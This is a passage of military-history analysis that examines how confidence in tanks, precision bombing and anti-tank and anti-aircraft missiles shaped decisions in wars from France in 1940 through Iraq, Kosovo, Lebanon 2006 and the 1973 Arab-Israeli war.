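The reviewer answered that such a French victory depends on a long series of "ifs", all favoring France. Even if the French had anticipated the attack, they would still have had slow commanders, poor supplies and an unwieldy chain of command. This is a good objection to May's imagined parade in Berlin, but the French could have changed the course of the war without defeating Germany. Holding the Meuse for another week might have been enough, by giving them time to bring troops back from Belgium.

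Another view is that much of the Germans' apparent luck came from how they commanded and communicated. German units typically acted on orders within minutes, while French units often took two or three days, according to HistoryNet. German commanders led from the front and told subordinates what to achieve but let them decide how. The German army had at least twelve times as many trained radio operators as the French. Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940* objects to Frieser's emphasis on chance, noting that Guderian deliberately had radios installed in German tanks.

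German troops crossed the Meuse at Dinant and Monthermé as well as at Sedan, so the breakthrough did not depend on one panic among French gunners. This is further evidence that it was not a pure accident, but the crossings are not fully independent evidence because all three were in the thinly held sector that Gamelin had neglected.

German training and command probably made the army likely to win battles against the French, but they did not make a six-week victory likely. Under the original plan, the same troops with the same tanks would have met the best Allied divisions head-on in Belgium, and might well have ended up in the long fight their generals expected. The new plan sent them against a weak point with no strong reserve behind it. Tanks and trucks then allowed them to reach the coast before the French could recover. The quality of the German tanks explains very little of the quick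 victory, and tanks played only a supporting part in the river crossing that made the advance possible.

Hitler was more confident than most of his generals, and he was right that the French would react slowly. But he was gambling, since a few better French decisions could have stopped him.

### More tanks and worse results

British forces soon showed that tanks alone did not guarantee victory. From the spring of 1941 they fought a German and Italian army under General Erwin Rommel in the Libyan and Egyptian desert, which seemed ideal for the all-tank warfare imagined in the 1920s. Kuo finds that the British had more tanks, infantry and artillery at the start of almost every battle. Their tanks were roughly as good as the German ones. But the British suffered a string of defeats until the summer of 1942, and they lost a great many tanks in the one major offensive that succeeded.

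The Germans usually did not fight tank against tank. They drew British tanks toward a screen of hidden anti-tank guns and saved their own for weaker targets, such as supply columns. Artillery could have suppressed the guns, and the British had plenty of it. But their armored units had trained to fight without it, and they charged the guns repeatedly. (Israeli tanks made a similar mistake against guided missiles, as "Judging new weapons by the last war: Israel in 1973" describes.)

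British commanders saw tanks as the main defense against other tanks, so infantry divisions wanted tanks nearby to protect them. In Operation Crusader in November 1941, this demand dispersed a large British tank force. In July 1942, British infantry took several positions at night, but German tanks destroyed whole brigades at dawn because the supporting weapons had not arrived.

The army did better once it went back to methods from 1918. Before the second battle of El Alamein, in October 1942, General Bernard Montgomery spent nearly two months rehearsing infantry, artillery and tanks together. His opening barrage destroyed up to half the enemy's anti-tank guns. He predicted a battle of ten to twelve days and 13,000 casualties, and was almost exactly right about both.

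Kuo blames the earlier failures on the conditions in which the British army had innovated. A force with more to do and less money is tempted to rely on one new capability and fund it by cutting older ones. The German army was growing in the 1930s, so it could add tanks without giving up its skill with infantry and artillery.

The desert battles support Kuo's claim that the all-tank doctrine did harm, but they do not show how much. By October 1942 the British also had better tanks from America, control of the air and much shorter supply lines than Rommel. Kuo leaves out the British victory over the Italians in the winter of 1940-41, arguing that Italian morale and equipment were poor and that the British armored division played only a small part. The second reason is hard to accept, because in February 1941 part of that division raced across the desert and trapped the retreating Italian army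 at Beda Fomm. Fast armored forces could do much of what Fuller and Liddell Hart had promised if the enemy was already beaten and had few ways to stop them.

### From France to the Soviet Union

The victory over France made Hitler much harder for his generals to contradict, because they had tried to prevent the attack in the west and had apparently been proved wrong. According to The New York Review of Books, the French collapse confirmed his belief in his own genius and strengthened his hold over the generals. The myth of blitzkrieg also took hold in Germany and, according to HistoryNet, came to keep Germans from seeing what had really happened in 1940.

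On July 31, 1940, Hitler told his commanders that he wanted to destroy the Soviet Union in a campaign starting the following May, which would leave five months before winter. General Erich Marcks, who wrote the army's first full study, estimated that the campaign would take nine to seventeen weeks. In a directive of December 18, Hitler ordered the armed forces to prepare to crush the Soviet Union quickly. Tanks were to surround the Soviet army near the border before it could retreat, and the planners expected Soviet resistance to collapse once that army was destroyed.

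The comparison with France should have worried the planners of Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union. Sedan is about 150 miles from the Channel, but Moscow was about 600 miles from the German lines, along much worse roads. The Channel had also trapped the Allies, while Soviet troops could keep retreating. The German army's supply staff calculated that its trucks could support an advance of about 300 miles before the army had to pause. Germany roughly doubled its number of panzer divisions, but largely by giving each one fewer tanks. The planners knew about these limits but assumed they would win before they mattered.

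German methods did work in battle. The Germans surrounded one Soviet army after another in the summer and autumn of 1941, and claimed more than 600,000 prisoners around Kiev alone. But the Soviet government kept raising new forces. General Franz Halder, chief of the army's general staff, wrote in his diary in August that the Germans had expected about 200 Soviet divisions and had already counted 360. The Germans who expected a quick victory were mostly right about what tanks could do to the Soviet armies, but wrong about how the Soviet state would react. France had sought an armistice after losing its best troops, but Stalin had far more territory and men left, and he faced an enemy who meant to enslave or kill much of his population.

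This mistake is difficult to separate from Nazi ideology. Hitler wrote in the 1920s, long before he commanded any tanks, that Germany should take land from Russia. He believed the Soviet state was a Jewish creation ruling over inferior people, and expected it to collapse under attack. A government with these beliefs could easily have predicted a short war even without its victory in France.

There were also better reasons to expect a Soviet defeat. Stalin had killed or imprisoned many of his senior officers in 1937 and 1938, and his army had performed badly against Finland in the winter of 1939-40. Germany had beaten Russia but not France in the First World War, so after France fell in 1940, Russia naturally seemed the easier opponent. In June 1941 the American secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told President Roosevelt that his military advisers expected Germany to win in one to three months.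 These advisers had also seen France fall, though they did not share Hitler's racial theories.

Hitler made conflicting remarks about whether better information would have stopped him from attacking the Soviet Union. Guderian wrote in his memoirs that in August 1941 Hitler said he would probably not have started the war if he had believed Guderian's prewar figures for Soviet tanks. In June 1942, in a secretly recorded conversation with the Finnish commander Carl Gustaf Mannerheim, Hitler said he would have attacked anyway. Guderian had reason to show that he had been right, while Hitler was justifying the war to an ally. The second remark is still easier to believe, because Hitler had long wanted to conquer land in the east.

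The victory in France made Hitler think that he could attack the Soviet Union in 1941, while still at war with Britain, though it probably did not give him the wish to do so. It also left his generals little inclined to object, and it affected how they prepared. They expected to leave only an occupation force in Russia after the autumn, so they planned winter clothing for only part of the army.

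## Precision weapons and the hope of paralyzing an enemy, 1991 to 2006

The Air Corps Tactical School had planned to paralyze a country by bombing a few well-chosen points. The results in the Second World War were disappointing, but later airmen could blame inaccurate bombing. By 1991 the United States had bombs that could hit a particular building, and some of its officers thought the old theory would now work.

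### How guided bombs find their targets

A *precision weapon* is a bomb, shell or missile that can correct its course on the way to its target. For a laser-guided bomb, someone in an aircraft or on the ground has to point a laser at the target. A sensor in the bomb's nose detects the laser's coded pulses as they reflect off the target, and a computer moves the fins to keep the reflection in the center of the sensor's view. Wind and aiming errors matter much less than they do for an ordinary bomb, but cloud, smoke or dust can block the light.

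A satellite-guided bomb carries a receiver for the Global Positioning System (GPS). Each GPS satellite broadcasts its position and the time, and the receiver calculates its distance from the satellite by how long the signal took to arrive. With signals from four satellites, it can work out its own position and correct its clock. The bomb then steers toward map coordinates that the crew entered before releasing it. This works at night and through cloud, but an enemy can jam the signals. If the coordinates are wrong, the bomb will still fly to them accurately. In May 1999 an American B-2 bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with satellite-guided bombs because officials had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav military supply agency.

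Hitting the target is only one of several things that must go right for bombing to make an enemy give in. Suppose Arland bombs a power station in Besk, hoping that a blackout will force the government to yield. Its bombs have a 90 percent chance of hitting. There is a 70 percent chance that Arland has picked the right building, a 50 percent chance that Besk cannot quickly replace the lost power, and a 30 percent chance that a long blackout makes the government yield. The plan then has about a 9 percent chance of success (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). With unguided bombs that hit 20 percent of the time, it would have about a 2 percent chance. Guidance makes the plan more than four times as likely to succeed, but it will still probably fail.

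American aircraft had destroyed bridges in North Vietnam with laser-guided bombs in 1972, but before 1991 nobody had used them to try to disable a whole state.

### The paralysis argument

Colonel John Warden, an American air force planner, set out the case for doing so in a chapter of Schneider and Grinter's *Battlefield of the Future*. His argument comes down to five premises:

1. A state is a system whose parts depend on one another.
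2. A limited number of points hold the system together. Warden arranges them in five rings, with the leadership at the center, followed by essentials such as electricity and oil, infrastructure, the population, and finally the armed forces.
3. An attacker with precision weapons can strike many of these points almost at once, before the enemy can repair the damage or move his defenses.
4. A state attacked in this way can no longer act effectively.
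5. Its leaders then give in, either because resistance costs too much or because they have no means of continuing it.

Warden calls this simultaneous attack *parallel war* and compares it to death by a thousand cuts. The Allies had bombed only a few places in Germany at a time, so the Germans could send fighters and repair crews wherever they were needed. In 1991 the American-led coalition struck more than 50 targets in Iraq in the first 90 minutes and more than 150 in the first day, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Firing for Effects*. Warden calculated that the first day's total was three times as many targets as American bombers based in Britain had hit in Germany in all of 1943.

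To show why leaders would yield, Warden imagines a drug lord who stands to lose his bank accounts, communications, cocaine plant and house unless he stops selling in one country. Warden thinks any rational person would agree at once. But the drug lord can agree and keep the rest of his business, while a ruler who expects to lose power if he surrenders has much less reason to agree.

Paralyzing a government can also make surrender harder, because its leader has to know how badly he is losing and be able to order his troops to stop. Warden himself thought that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, failed for weeks to understand what the bombing was doing to him, partly because the first strikes had disrupted his communications. Warden concluded that an attacker may have to tell the enemy what it has lost.

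Colonel Richard Szafranski, who debates Warden in the same book, doubted that parallel war was new, because American nuclear plans had long included simultaneous strikes. He thought the approach might work against smaller industrial states but would do little against insurgents or terrorists.

### The 1991 campaign and its auditors

Iraq occupied Kuwait in August 1990. West writes in *Warden and ACTS* that Warden's plan for driving Iraq out, Instant Thunder, became part of a four-phase campaign. The bombing began on January 17, 1991, and lasted 43 days, and the main ground attack took up only the last 100 hours. Some planners had hoped that bombing alone would make Iraq leave Kuwait.

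The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, later checked the claims the armed forces and manufacturers had made about their weapons. It compared records of air strikes with wartime damage reports and interviewed 108 pilots. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) is the fuller public version of its findings.

| Claim | GAO's finding |
|---|---|
| F-117 stealth aircraft hit with 80 percent of their bombs | Between 41 and 60 percent of planned F-117 strikes hit the target |
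| The most advanced laser-guided bomb needs one bomb per target | Crews dropped an average of four on each of 20 sampled targets, and never fewer than two |
| F-117s struck 37 important targets on the first night | They reported hits on 21 of the 37 |
| The A-6 attack aircraft could find and destroy targets in any weather | Cloud, haze, smoke and humidity interfered with the sensors that guided weapons needed |

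The first row depends partly on what counts as an attempt. F-117 crews released a bomb on only about 75 percent of their planned strikes. If 80 percent of those bombs hit, a planned strike had a 60 percent chance of success (0.75 × 0.80). About a third of the reported hits lacked supporting evidence or conflicted with other records. Excluding those hits lowers the chance to about 40 percent, close to the auditors' lower figure. Some of the doubtful hits were probably real, so the true rate may have been higher.

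The war was a poor test of what precision weapons could do by themselves. Guided weapons made up only 8 percent of the munitions used but 84 percent of the cost. An average laser-guided bomb cost more than $30,000, while an unguided one cost $649. The coalition used, on average, 11 tons of guided munitions and 44 tons of unguided ones on each target it destroyed. Intelligence staff assessed the damage to only 357 of 862 strategic targets.

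The Pentagon did not dispute these conclusions, but *GAO Launches a Dud*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, objected that an earlier summary gave the impression that stealth aircraft and guided bombs had performed no better than older, cheaper systems. The magazine had a point about guided bombs, since GAO accepted that crews needed far fewer of them than unguided bombs to hit a small target. GAO could not reliably rank the aircraft, because they had often bombed the same targets.

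The audit's findings on the effects of accurate bombing do more to undermine the paralysis argument. Iraq's electricity supply fell from about 9,500 megawatts to 2,500 within days, and later to about 1,000, but nobody found evidence that the blackout made Saddam less popular. The bombers knocked out most of the country's oil refining, but the army had enough fuel stored for weeks or months. They destroyed more than half of the communications targets that intelligence staff assessed, but Saddam could still direct many of his forces.

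Precision did not help against targets the coalition could not find. The coalition bombed less than 15 percent of Iraq's nuclear facilities because it did not know about the rest. It also had no confirmed hits on the mobile launchers Iraq used to fire Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. Aircraft hunting the launchers went to 42 launch sites but dropped bombs on only eight occasions. (The section "Weapons that passed their tests and failed in combat" covers the Patriot missiles meant to stop the Scuds.)

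### Pape's alternative

The political scientist Robert Pape studied more than thirty bombing campaigns for *Bombing to Win* (1996). As Just Security summarizes the book, he distinguishes four ways bombing might make a government give in. *Punishment* hurts its people, *risk* threatens them with gradually increasing harm, *decapitation* tries to kill or isolate its leaders, and *denial* convinces it that its military strategy cannot work. Denial has by far the best record. A government may accept terrible losses while it thinks it can still get what it is fighting for, but it has little reason to accept them once it stops believing that.

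Pape's finding fits 1991 quite well. Iraq's army hoped to make an attack on Kuwait too costly for the coalition. By the start of the ground attack, nine of Iraq's regular armored and mechanized divisions had lost an average of 48 percent of their tanks, according to one estimate that GAO reports. Three divisions of the Republican Guard, Saddam's best troops, had lost an average of 21 percent. On February 22, two days before the ground attack, Iraq accepted a Soviet proposal that it withdraw from Kuwait over three weeks, but the United States rejected the terms. The bombing had therefore moved Saddam some way toward giving in, but the destruction of his army explains this at least as well as the blackout in Baghdad does.

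### Kosovo, 1999

By early 1999 Yugoslavia's president, Slobodan Milosevic, had spent a year fighting ethnic Albanian rebels in Kosovo, a province of Serbia. His forces had driven hundreds of thousands of people from their homes. NATO began bombing on March 24, after he rejected a settlement that would have brought a NATO-led force into the province. NATO's leaders expected a brief campaign and had ruled out a ground war, according to Brookings' *Winning Ugly* (2016). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Airpower Made It Work* (1999) describes a first plan for a few days of strikes on about 50 approved targets.

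Some of this confidence came from Bosnia, where NATO had bombed Serb forces in 1995 and Milosevic had then agreed to a peace at Dayton, Ohio. But Time pointed out that the Serbs had also been losing territory to a Croatian ground offensive. The more recent bombing of Iraq should have worried NATO. Brookings notes that the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days in December 1998 without getting weapons inspectors back in.

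During the 78-day war over Kosovo, Serb forces expelled about 800,000 people from the province and killed up to 10,000. NATO could not stop this from the air because the Serbs dispersed their vehicles and hid them under trees and among houses. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Assumptions Fall in Kosovo* reports that after a month the US Air Force was running short of cruise missiles and of guided weapons that worked in bad weather.

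Lieutenant General Michael Short, who ran the air campaign, thought NATO had started too gently. "I'd have gone for the head of the snake on the first night," he says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Balkan Air War*, meaning he would have turned off the lights in Belgrade. This might have shortened the war, but there is reason to doubt that the war would have ended in days. Hosmer (2001), in *The Conflict over Kosovo*, reports that Serbs rallied behind Milosevic at first and began to tire of the war only after about a month. If Milosevic had surrendered earlier, he might have lost power.

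Milosevic accepted NATO's terms on June 3. Hosmer thinks he did so mainly because Russia had endorsed NATO's key demands and he expected far heavier bombing if he refused. The damage to Serbia's economy, including his associates' factories, also put pressure on him. His army in Kosovo had survived largely intact, and he seems to have worried little about its losses.

That is awkward for Pape, since it suggests the threat of more punishment worked and denial did not. Brookings puts more weight on NATO's talk of a ground invasion, which fits his finding better because an invasion could have taken Kosovo whatever Milosevic decided. Hosmer relies partly on Milosevic's own explanation, and a defeated leader would rather say he had saved his people from destruction than say he had feared losing a battle. But other Serb leaders also spoke of the bombing that would follow a refusal, so the threat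 was probably real to them. The final terms were also easier to accept because they dropped NATO's right to move its forces throughout Yugoslavia and a planned procedure for settling Kosovo's future that Serbs expected to lead to independence.

NATO may well have started bombing when it did because it believed the campaign would be short. President Bill Clinton faced a hostile Congress and had avoided sending soldiers into likely combat since a disastrous operation in Somalia in 1993. It is hard to imagine NATO's nineteen governments agreeing to bomb in March if they had expected 78 days of bombing and the expulsion of most of Kosovo's Albanians. They did carry on when the war proved longer and worse than they had expected, but by then the expulsions and the risk to the alliance's reputation had given them new reasons to fight.

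NATO's leaders in the 1999 Kosovo war were mistaken mostly about Milosevic. Precision weapons contributed by making it seem safe to test whether he would give in. The bombing was fairly safe for NATO's own crews. The alliance lost two jets in combat, and none of its forces died in action. *Operation Allied Force* (Lambeth, 2001) concludes that air power was crucial to the outcome but that NATO used it poorly.

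### Iraq, 2003

In 1996 the American strategists Harlan Ullman and James Wade proposed that US forces win by "shock and awe", striking so fast and hard that the enemy would see no point in resisting. The phrase became the popular name for the bombing of Baghdad in March 2003. American and British aircraft dropped 29,199 bombs during the invasion, nearly two-thirds of them guided, according to Human Rights Watch's *Conduct of the Air War*.

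The war opened on March 20 with a decapitation strike on a farm outside Baghdad where the Americans believed Saddam was staying, but he was not there. The United States launched 50 strikes on Iraqi leaders and killed none of its intended targets. The four strikes that Human Rights Watch investigated killed 42 civilians.

Slate blamed the intelligence, since the bombs had landed exactly where crews aimed them. The Americans often located a leader by intercepting calls from his satellite phone, which they could place only to within 100 meters. He could have been anywhere in an area of about 31,400 square meters, a hundred times the area in which a bomb accurate to within 10 meters would land. The call also did not prove who was holding the phone. Dawn's *US air strikes on Iraq failed, says paper* reports that officials told a newspaper they suspected Iraqi deception.

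The strikes continued partly because nobody assessed their results properly. A senior official at the American headquarters told Human Rights Watch that damage assessment could not keep up with the fighting. Between the end of major combat and mid-November, 40 of the 55 most wanted Iraqis died or were taken into custody. American soldiers found Saddam in December.

US Air Force doctrine, as Just Security describes it, now holds that attacks on leaders work best against a single authoritarian figure who is hard to replace. Saddam came close to that description, so killing him might have ended the war sooner. (The air strike that killed Iran's supreme leader in 2026 comes up in "The war on Iran since February 2026 and belief in AI-assisted air power".)

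Baghdad still fell on April 9, less than three weeks after the invasion began, to a ground force much smaller than the one that had freed Kuwait. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* credits guided weapons, stealth and better surveillance with the quick victories over Iraq's army in both wars. In 1991 the coalition also lost far fewer aircraft than its planners had expected, with 1.7 lost or damaged for every 1,000 strikes.

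It is less clear how far that result would apply to other enemies. Warden thought Iraq might have been the best-prepared country in the world for an air attack, so he expected a method that worked there to work elsewhere. GAO concluded nearly the opposite about 1991. Iraq had designed its air defenses against smaller attacks from Iran and Israel, and it hardly used jamming or its own fighters. The desert offered little cover, many front-line troops already had low morale, and the coalition had almost six months to prepare. By 2003 the Iraqi army was weaker still, after one defeat and twelve years of sanctions.

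The American government was right about the battle but badly misjudged the occupation. In February 2003 General Eric Shinseki, the army's chief of staff, told Congress that controlling Iraq after an invasion might take several hundred thousand soldiers. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, called such estimates "wildly off the mark". American troops stayed until 2011, and nearly 4,500 of them died.

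President George W. Bush's administration would probably have wanted to remove Saddam even without faith in precision weapons. Its main public argument for war was that he had chemical and biological weapons and was seeking nuclear ones. But the prospect of a quick victory with a small force made the war look like a limited commitment. It is uncertain whether Bush would have invaded if he had expected eight years of fighting, but Congress would have been much harder to persuade.

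### Lebanon, 2006

On July 12, 2006, fighters from Hezbollah, a Lebanese armed movement, crossed into Israel, killed three soldiers and captured two. The Israeli government approved a large air attack that evening. The Israeli military's chief of staff, Dan Halutz, was a former air force commander.

At the start of the attack, Israeli aircraft destroyed most of the known launchers for Hezbollah's longer-range rockets in little more than half an hour. Israeli intelligence had spent years locating these rockets, many of them hidden in houses. But Hezbollah also had thousands of short-range rockets, which a few men could set up in an orchard and fire within minutes. It fired about 4,000 rockets in 34 days, an average of nearly 120 a day, including about 250 on the last full day of the war.

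Israel faced the same problem that the Americans had faced with the Scuds. Its aircraft could destroy a launcher whose position they knew, but they could not find small launchers before they fired. Hezbollah also did not need a power grid or a central headquarters to keep firing. Szafranski had doubted that parallel war would work against an organization like this. In Pape's terms, Hezbollah's strategy was to keep firing until Israel stopped, and bombing Beirut did not prevent that.

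The Israeli government waited until August 11 to order a large ground offensive, and a ceasefire took effect less than three days later. By then the war had killed more than 1,000 people in Lebanon, most of them civilians, and about 160 Israelis.

In its first findings, published in April 2007, a government inquiry under the retired judge Eliyahu Winograd concluded that Prime Minister Ehud Olmert and his ministers had decided on an immediate, intensive attack without a detailed plan. A careful study would have shown that Hezbollah was bound to respond with rockets, and that only a long and costly ground operation could stop the short-range ones. Nobody explained this clearly to the ministers before they voted. In its final report, in January 2008, the commission said that Israel had gone to war before choosing between a short, sharp blow from a distance and a large ground operation.

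These findings make Lebanon the clearest of the three cases in which trust in air power helped to cause a war. The ministers did not want a large ground operation. Israel had responded with restraint when Hezbollah captured three soldiers in October 2000, and the commission criticized the government for not considering a similar policy, or a more limited strike, in 2006. If the ministers had known that air attacks could not stop the rockets, they might well have chosen restraint or a limited strike. But they would still have faced strong public pressure to retaliate, and even a limited strike could have led to a wider war.

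## Judging new weapons by the last war: Israel in 1973

Israel expected too much of its own air force in 2006, but in October 1973 it misjudged its enemies' weapons. Egypt and Syria attacked that month with Soviet-made missiles that Israeli intelligence already knew about, and within 36 hours about half of Israel's tanks in the Sinai were out of action.

The Israeli armed forces had discounted these missiles because their own methods had won the last war, when the enemy had few such weapons or none. Israel had most of the facts. The Jewish Chronicle reports that Israeli intelligence knew of both the anti-tank and the anti-aircraft missiles but did not grasp what they could do in large numbers. American forces in Korea, by contrast, had needed better intelligence when they met the MiG-15, a Soviet jet fighter, in November 1950. According to the military historian Con Crane in *The Danger of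 Technological Surprise*, nobody had thought the Soviet Union could build such an aircraft.

Israel had owned a similar anti-tank missile, the French SS-11, but had apparently retired it before the war. The CIA's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (1975) could not explain why.

### The lessons of six days

In June 1967 Israel beat Egypt, Jordan and Syria in six days. Its aircraft destroyed 304 Egyptian planes on the ground, and its tanks then crossed the Sinai with little or no infantry beside them. A French general compared the campaign to Germany's victory over France in 1940. Israel lost 983 dead and captured Syria's Golan Heights and the whole Sinai up to the Suez Canal.

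In *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (1996), the US Army historian George Gawrych argues that Israel then prepared to fight the same war again. By 1973 the air force received more than half of the defense budget. The army turned infantry brigades into tank units and neglected its artillery, because it expected aircraft to serve as "flying artillery".

Each of these choices depended on the others, so two new weapons could upset the whole system. If aircraft could not support the tanks, the army had too few guns to replace the aircraft, and if enemy infantry could destroy tanks at long range, it had too few foot soldiers to drive that infantry off.

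Israelis also remembered 1967 selectively. According to the CIA, they recalled the Egyptian soldiers who had thrown away their shoes to run faster in the sand, but forgot those who had kept returning to a pass near the Mediterranean coast and held up the Israeli advance.

### Two missiles and a shallow advance

The anti-tank missile was the Sagger, which a soldier could carry. He steered it with a joystick, which sent commands down a thin wire that unwound behind the missile. It could reach roughly 3,000 meters, about as far as an Israeli tank gun, but the flight took 20 to 30 seconds and the operator had to guide it the whole way. He needed constant practice on a simulator. The Sagger could not hit very close targets, so Egyptian infantry also carried the RPG-7, an unguided rocket for use within a few hundred meters.

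The SA-6 was an anti-aircraft missile fired from a tracked vehicle. A radar pointed a beam at an aircraft, and the missile homed in on the reflection. Israeli aircraft could not jam it.

Egypt made the SA-6 more dangerous by combining it with other weapons. Israeli pilots could cope fairly well with an older missile, the SA-2, by jamming and maneuvering. But Egypt's radars worked on many frequencies, and no aircraft could carry enough jammers for all of them. A pilot who dived to escape the large missiles came within range of guns and of the SA-7, a small shoulder-fired missile. Egypt had about 60 missile batteries and more than 2,000 anti-aircraft guns behind the canal.

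These defenses limited how far Egypt could advance. The older missiles took about nine hours to move, and from the west bank they covered only about 20 kilometers of the Sinai, by Gawrych's estimate. The mountain passes that control the peninsula were 50 to 55 kilometers away. Egypt's planners therefore decided to stop 12 to 15 kilometers beyond the canal. President Anwar Sadat had told his commanders in 1971 to plan only what they could do, even if that meant holding just ten centimeters of the Sinai. He wanted to shock Israel and the United States into negotiating.

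Egyptian infantry would cross first, in small boats, and hold off Israeli tanks with missiles while engineers built bridges. A high sand wall on the Israeli side blocked vehicles. Israeli planners expected the Egyptians to need at least a day to break through it and establish a sizable bridgehead. The Egyptians found that powerful water pumps could wash a gap in the wall in two or three hours. Israeli observers had watched them practice this on a model wall in December 1971 but had not concluded that Egypt would use the method in war.

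### The first three days

The attack began at about 2 p.m. on October 6. Israel had 250 or 293 tanks in the Sinai (the CIA gives both figures). Small groups of tanks drove toward the canal without infantry, many trying to rescue the garrisons of the forts along the bank, and ran into the missile teams. Within 24 hours, 150 to 160 tanks were out of action, though mechanics soon repaired many of them. One brigade went from 50 tanks to 11.

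The air force had detailed plans for destroying the missile batteries, but it had assumed that it would have time to carry them out before it had to help the army, according to *Airpower in 20th Century*. On October 7 it began Operation Tagar to destroy the Egyptian batteries. It called off the operation after the first wave, which damaged seven air bases and lost two aircraft, according to Wikipedia's *Operation Tagar*. Syrian tanks were breaking through on the Golan Heights, close to Israeli towns, and the air force had to help stop them.

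Over the canal, Israeli pilots spent the first four days attacking the bridges, which Egypt had defended especially heavily.

| Israeli aircraft in 1973 | Sorties (single flights) | Lost | Lost per 100 sorties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian front, October 6-9 | 1,897 | 32 | 1.7 |
| Egyptian front, October 10-24 | About 6,500 | 19 | 0.3 |
| Syrian front, whole war | About 2,800 | 51 | 1.8 |

These losses hurt a small air force, but the rate was not unusual. On the first day of the 1967 war, Israel had lost 3.9 aircraft per 100 sorties. An early article in Army Aviation Magazine called the SA-6 the most potent Arab air defense and repeated a UN observer's claim that it had shot down 30 aircraft in one day over Syria. The CIA later attributed only 40 of Israel's 109 aircraft losses to all the large missiles, and 31 to guns.

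The missiles' greater effect was to change how the Israelis flew. Pilots found the risk acceptable above 10,000 feet, but from there their bombs often missed. They could no longer circle over the battlefield looking for targets, and they almost gave up strafing and napalm, which required long, low approaches. The Egyptian bridges stayed in use, and Israeli tanks had to fight without the aircraft that served as their artillery.

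On October 8 an Israeli armored division attacked toward the bridges. It made good progress in the morning, but in the afternoon Egyptian infantry drove it back with the heaviest anti-tank missile fire of the war. One battalion charged into an ambush and lost nearly all its tanks. Egypt then showed the battalion's captured commander in a television broadcast that people in Israel could receive. Ariel Sharon, who commanded another division, wrote in a passage quoted by Michael Doran that he saw "not fear but bewilderment" on the faces of retreating soldiers.

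### Recovery, and Egypt's attack of October 14

Tank crews changed their methods within days. One tank in each group watched for missile launches and warned the others, who had perhaps 20 seconds to take cover. Crews also fired at the launch point, since an operator who flinched usually lost control of his missile. The best answer was the old method of sending infantry with the tanks. In the meantime, the Israelis stayed on the defensive and let the Egyptians come to them. According to the CIA, they had made the missile threat manageable within four or five days.

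The Israeli officer Meir Finkel argues in *On Flexibility* that efforts to predict an enemy's weapons and methods generally fail, so armies should learn to recover from surprise, according to a summary on Open Road Media's website. Israel's recovery in 1973 supports his advice about surprise, because it depended on well-trained crews and junior officers who were used to improvising. His claim about prediction fits less well, because nobody had to predict the Sagger. The army could have staged an exercise in which infantry with the army's own SS-11 missiles defended a position against unsupported tanks.

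On October 14, Egypt attacked toward the passes with tanks from the two armored divisions it had just brought across the canal. It may have been trying to help Syria, which was losing badly, or carrying out a planned second phase. General Saad al-Shazli, the Egyptian chief of staff, had opposed any such advance as suicidal because it would take Egyptian forces beyond the protection of their missiles. Israel lost very few tanks that day. Egypt lost more than 200, including 118 of about 205 in two brigades of one division.

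The lack of missile cover explains only part of this defeat. The CIA found that Israeli tanks, not aircraft, had destroyed nearly all of those 118. When the Egyptians advanced, they also left behind the dug-in infantry whose Saggers had protected the bridgehead. Saggers worked best from fixed positions, so the attackers gave up much of their protection against tanks as well as aircraft.

The next night, Israeli forces began crossing the canal in the other direction. Their ground troops overran missile batteries on the west bank, which allowed the air force to return in strength. Before the war, the Israelis had expected the opposite, that aircraft would clear the way for the tanks. By the ceasefire of October 24, Israeli forces had surrounded Egypt's Third Army.

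### How each side's beliefs contributed to the war

Egypt's confidence in its missiles was largely justified, and it helped persuade Sadat to go to war. His war minister, General Muhammad Sadiq, had wanted to wait until Egypt could defeat Israel in a major campaign. Sadiq stressed the weakness of the Egyptian air force and cited army studies predicting 17,000 casualties in the crossing alone. Sadat dismissed him in October 1972. The plan for a shallow advance made up for the weak air force, but only while the troops stayed within range of the missiles. Without the missiles, Egypt would have had no good defense against Israeli aircraft and tanks, and Sadat would probably have had to wait or put pressure on Israel some other way.

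But the missiles were not enough to cause the war. Egypt had largely completed its air defenses along the canal by early 1971, but Sadat did not attack until more than two years later. The CIA attributed his decision to attack to both growing military confidence and frustration over failed diplomacy, which fits the timing better.

O'Hanlon's argument does not cover this case, because Sadat did not expect to defeat Israel and was mostly right about what his weapons could do. He made a bolder political forecast, that a limited success would change American and Israeli policy. Egypt recovered the whole Sinai under a peace treaty signed in 1979, in large part because of American mediation and a ceasefire that came before Israel could destroy the surrounded army.

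Syria had the same kinds of missiles but tried to retake the entire Golan at once, with tanks in front and too little infantry behind them. By October 11 it may have lost 800 of the 1,100 tanks it had committed. The CIA thought both Arab armies had also misread 1967, blaming their defeat on the Israeli air force alone and concluding that their troops could deal with the Israeli army on acceptable terms if Israeli aircraft were kept away. The tank battles on the Golan and in the Sinai showed this was too optimistic.

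Israel's overconfidence mainly led it to neglect a threat, as Russia had before Japan attacked in 1904. It left the army badly prepared but did not give Egypt its motive for attacking. It may still have made war more likely by making Israel less interested in a compromise. Sadat believed this, and according to Gawrych, he set out to discredit the Israeli assumption that military strength would deter any attempt to regain the lost land. But the United States was in no hurry for a settlement either. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, thought a long stalemate would work in America's favor.

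### Would more warning have helped?

Israel also did not expect an attack. The head of military intelligence, Major General Eliyahu Ze'ira, had promised about 48 hours' warning, but the government got nine and a half. He told it to expect the attack at 6 p.m., but the attack began at 2 p.m.

An American review after the war called the intelligence Israel and the United States had beforehand "plentiful, ominous, and often accurate" (Penney, 2012, *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*). According to Brookings, King Hussein of Jordan had flown to Tel Aviv in September to pass on what Sadat and the Syrian president, Hafez al-Assad, had told him. But in May a similar alarm had led Israel to order an expensive mobilization against the advice of military intelligence, and no war had followed. That made Ze'ira's reassurances in October easier to believe.

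Israel's failure to expect an attack was connected to its misjudgment of the missiles. Israeli intelligence assumed that Egypt would not start a major war until it had aircraft that could challenge Israel's, along with bombers or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel. Intelligence officials overlooked the possibility that anti-aircraft missiles could protect an army well enough for a short advance. An analyst who took these missiles seriously would have had less reason to dismiss the troops gathering at the canal.

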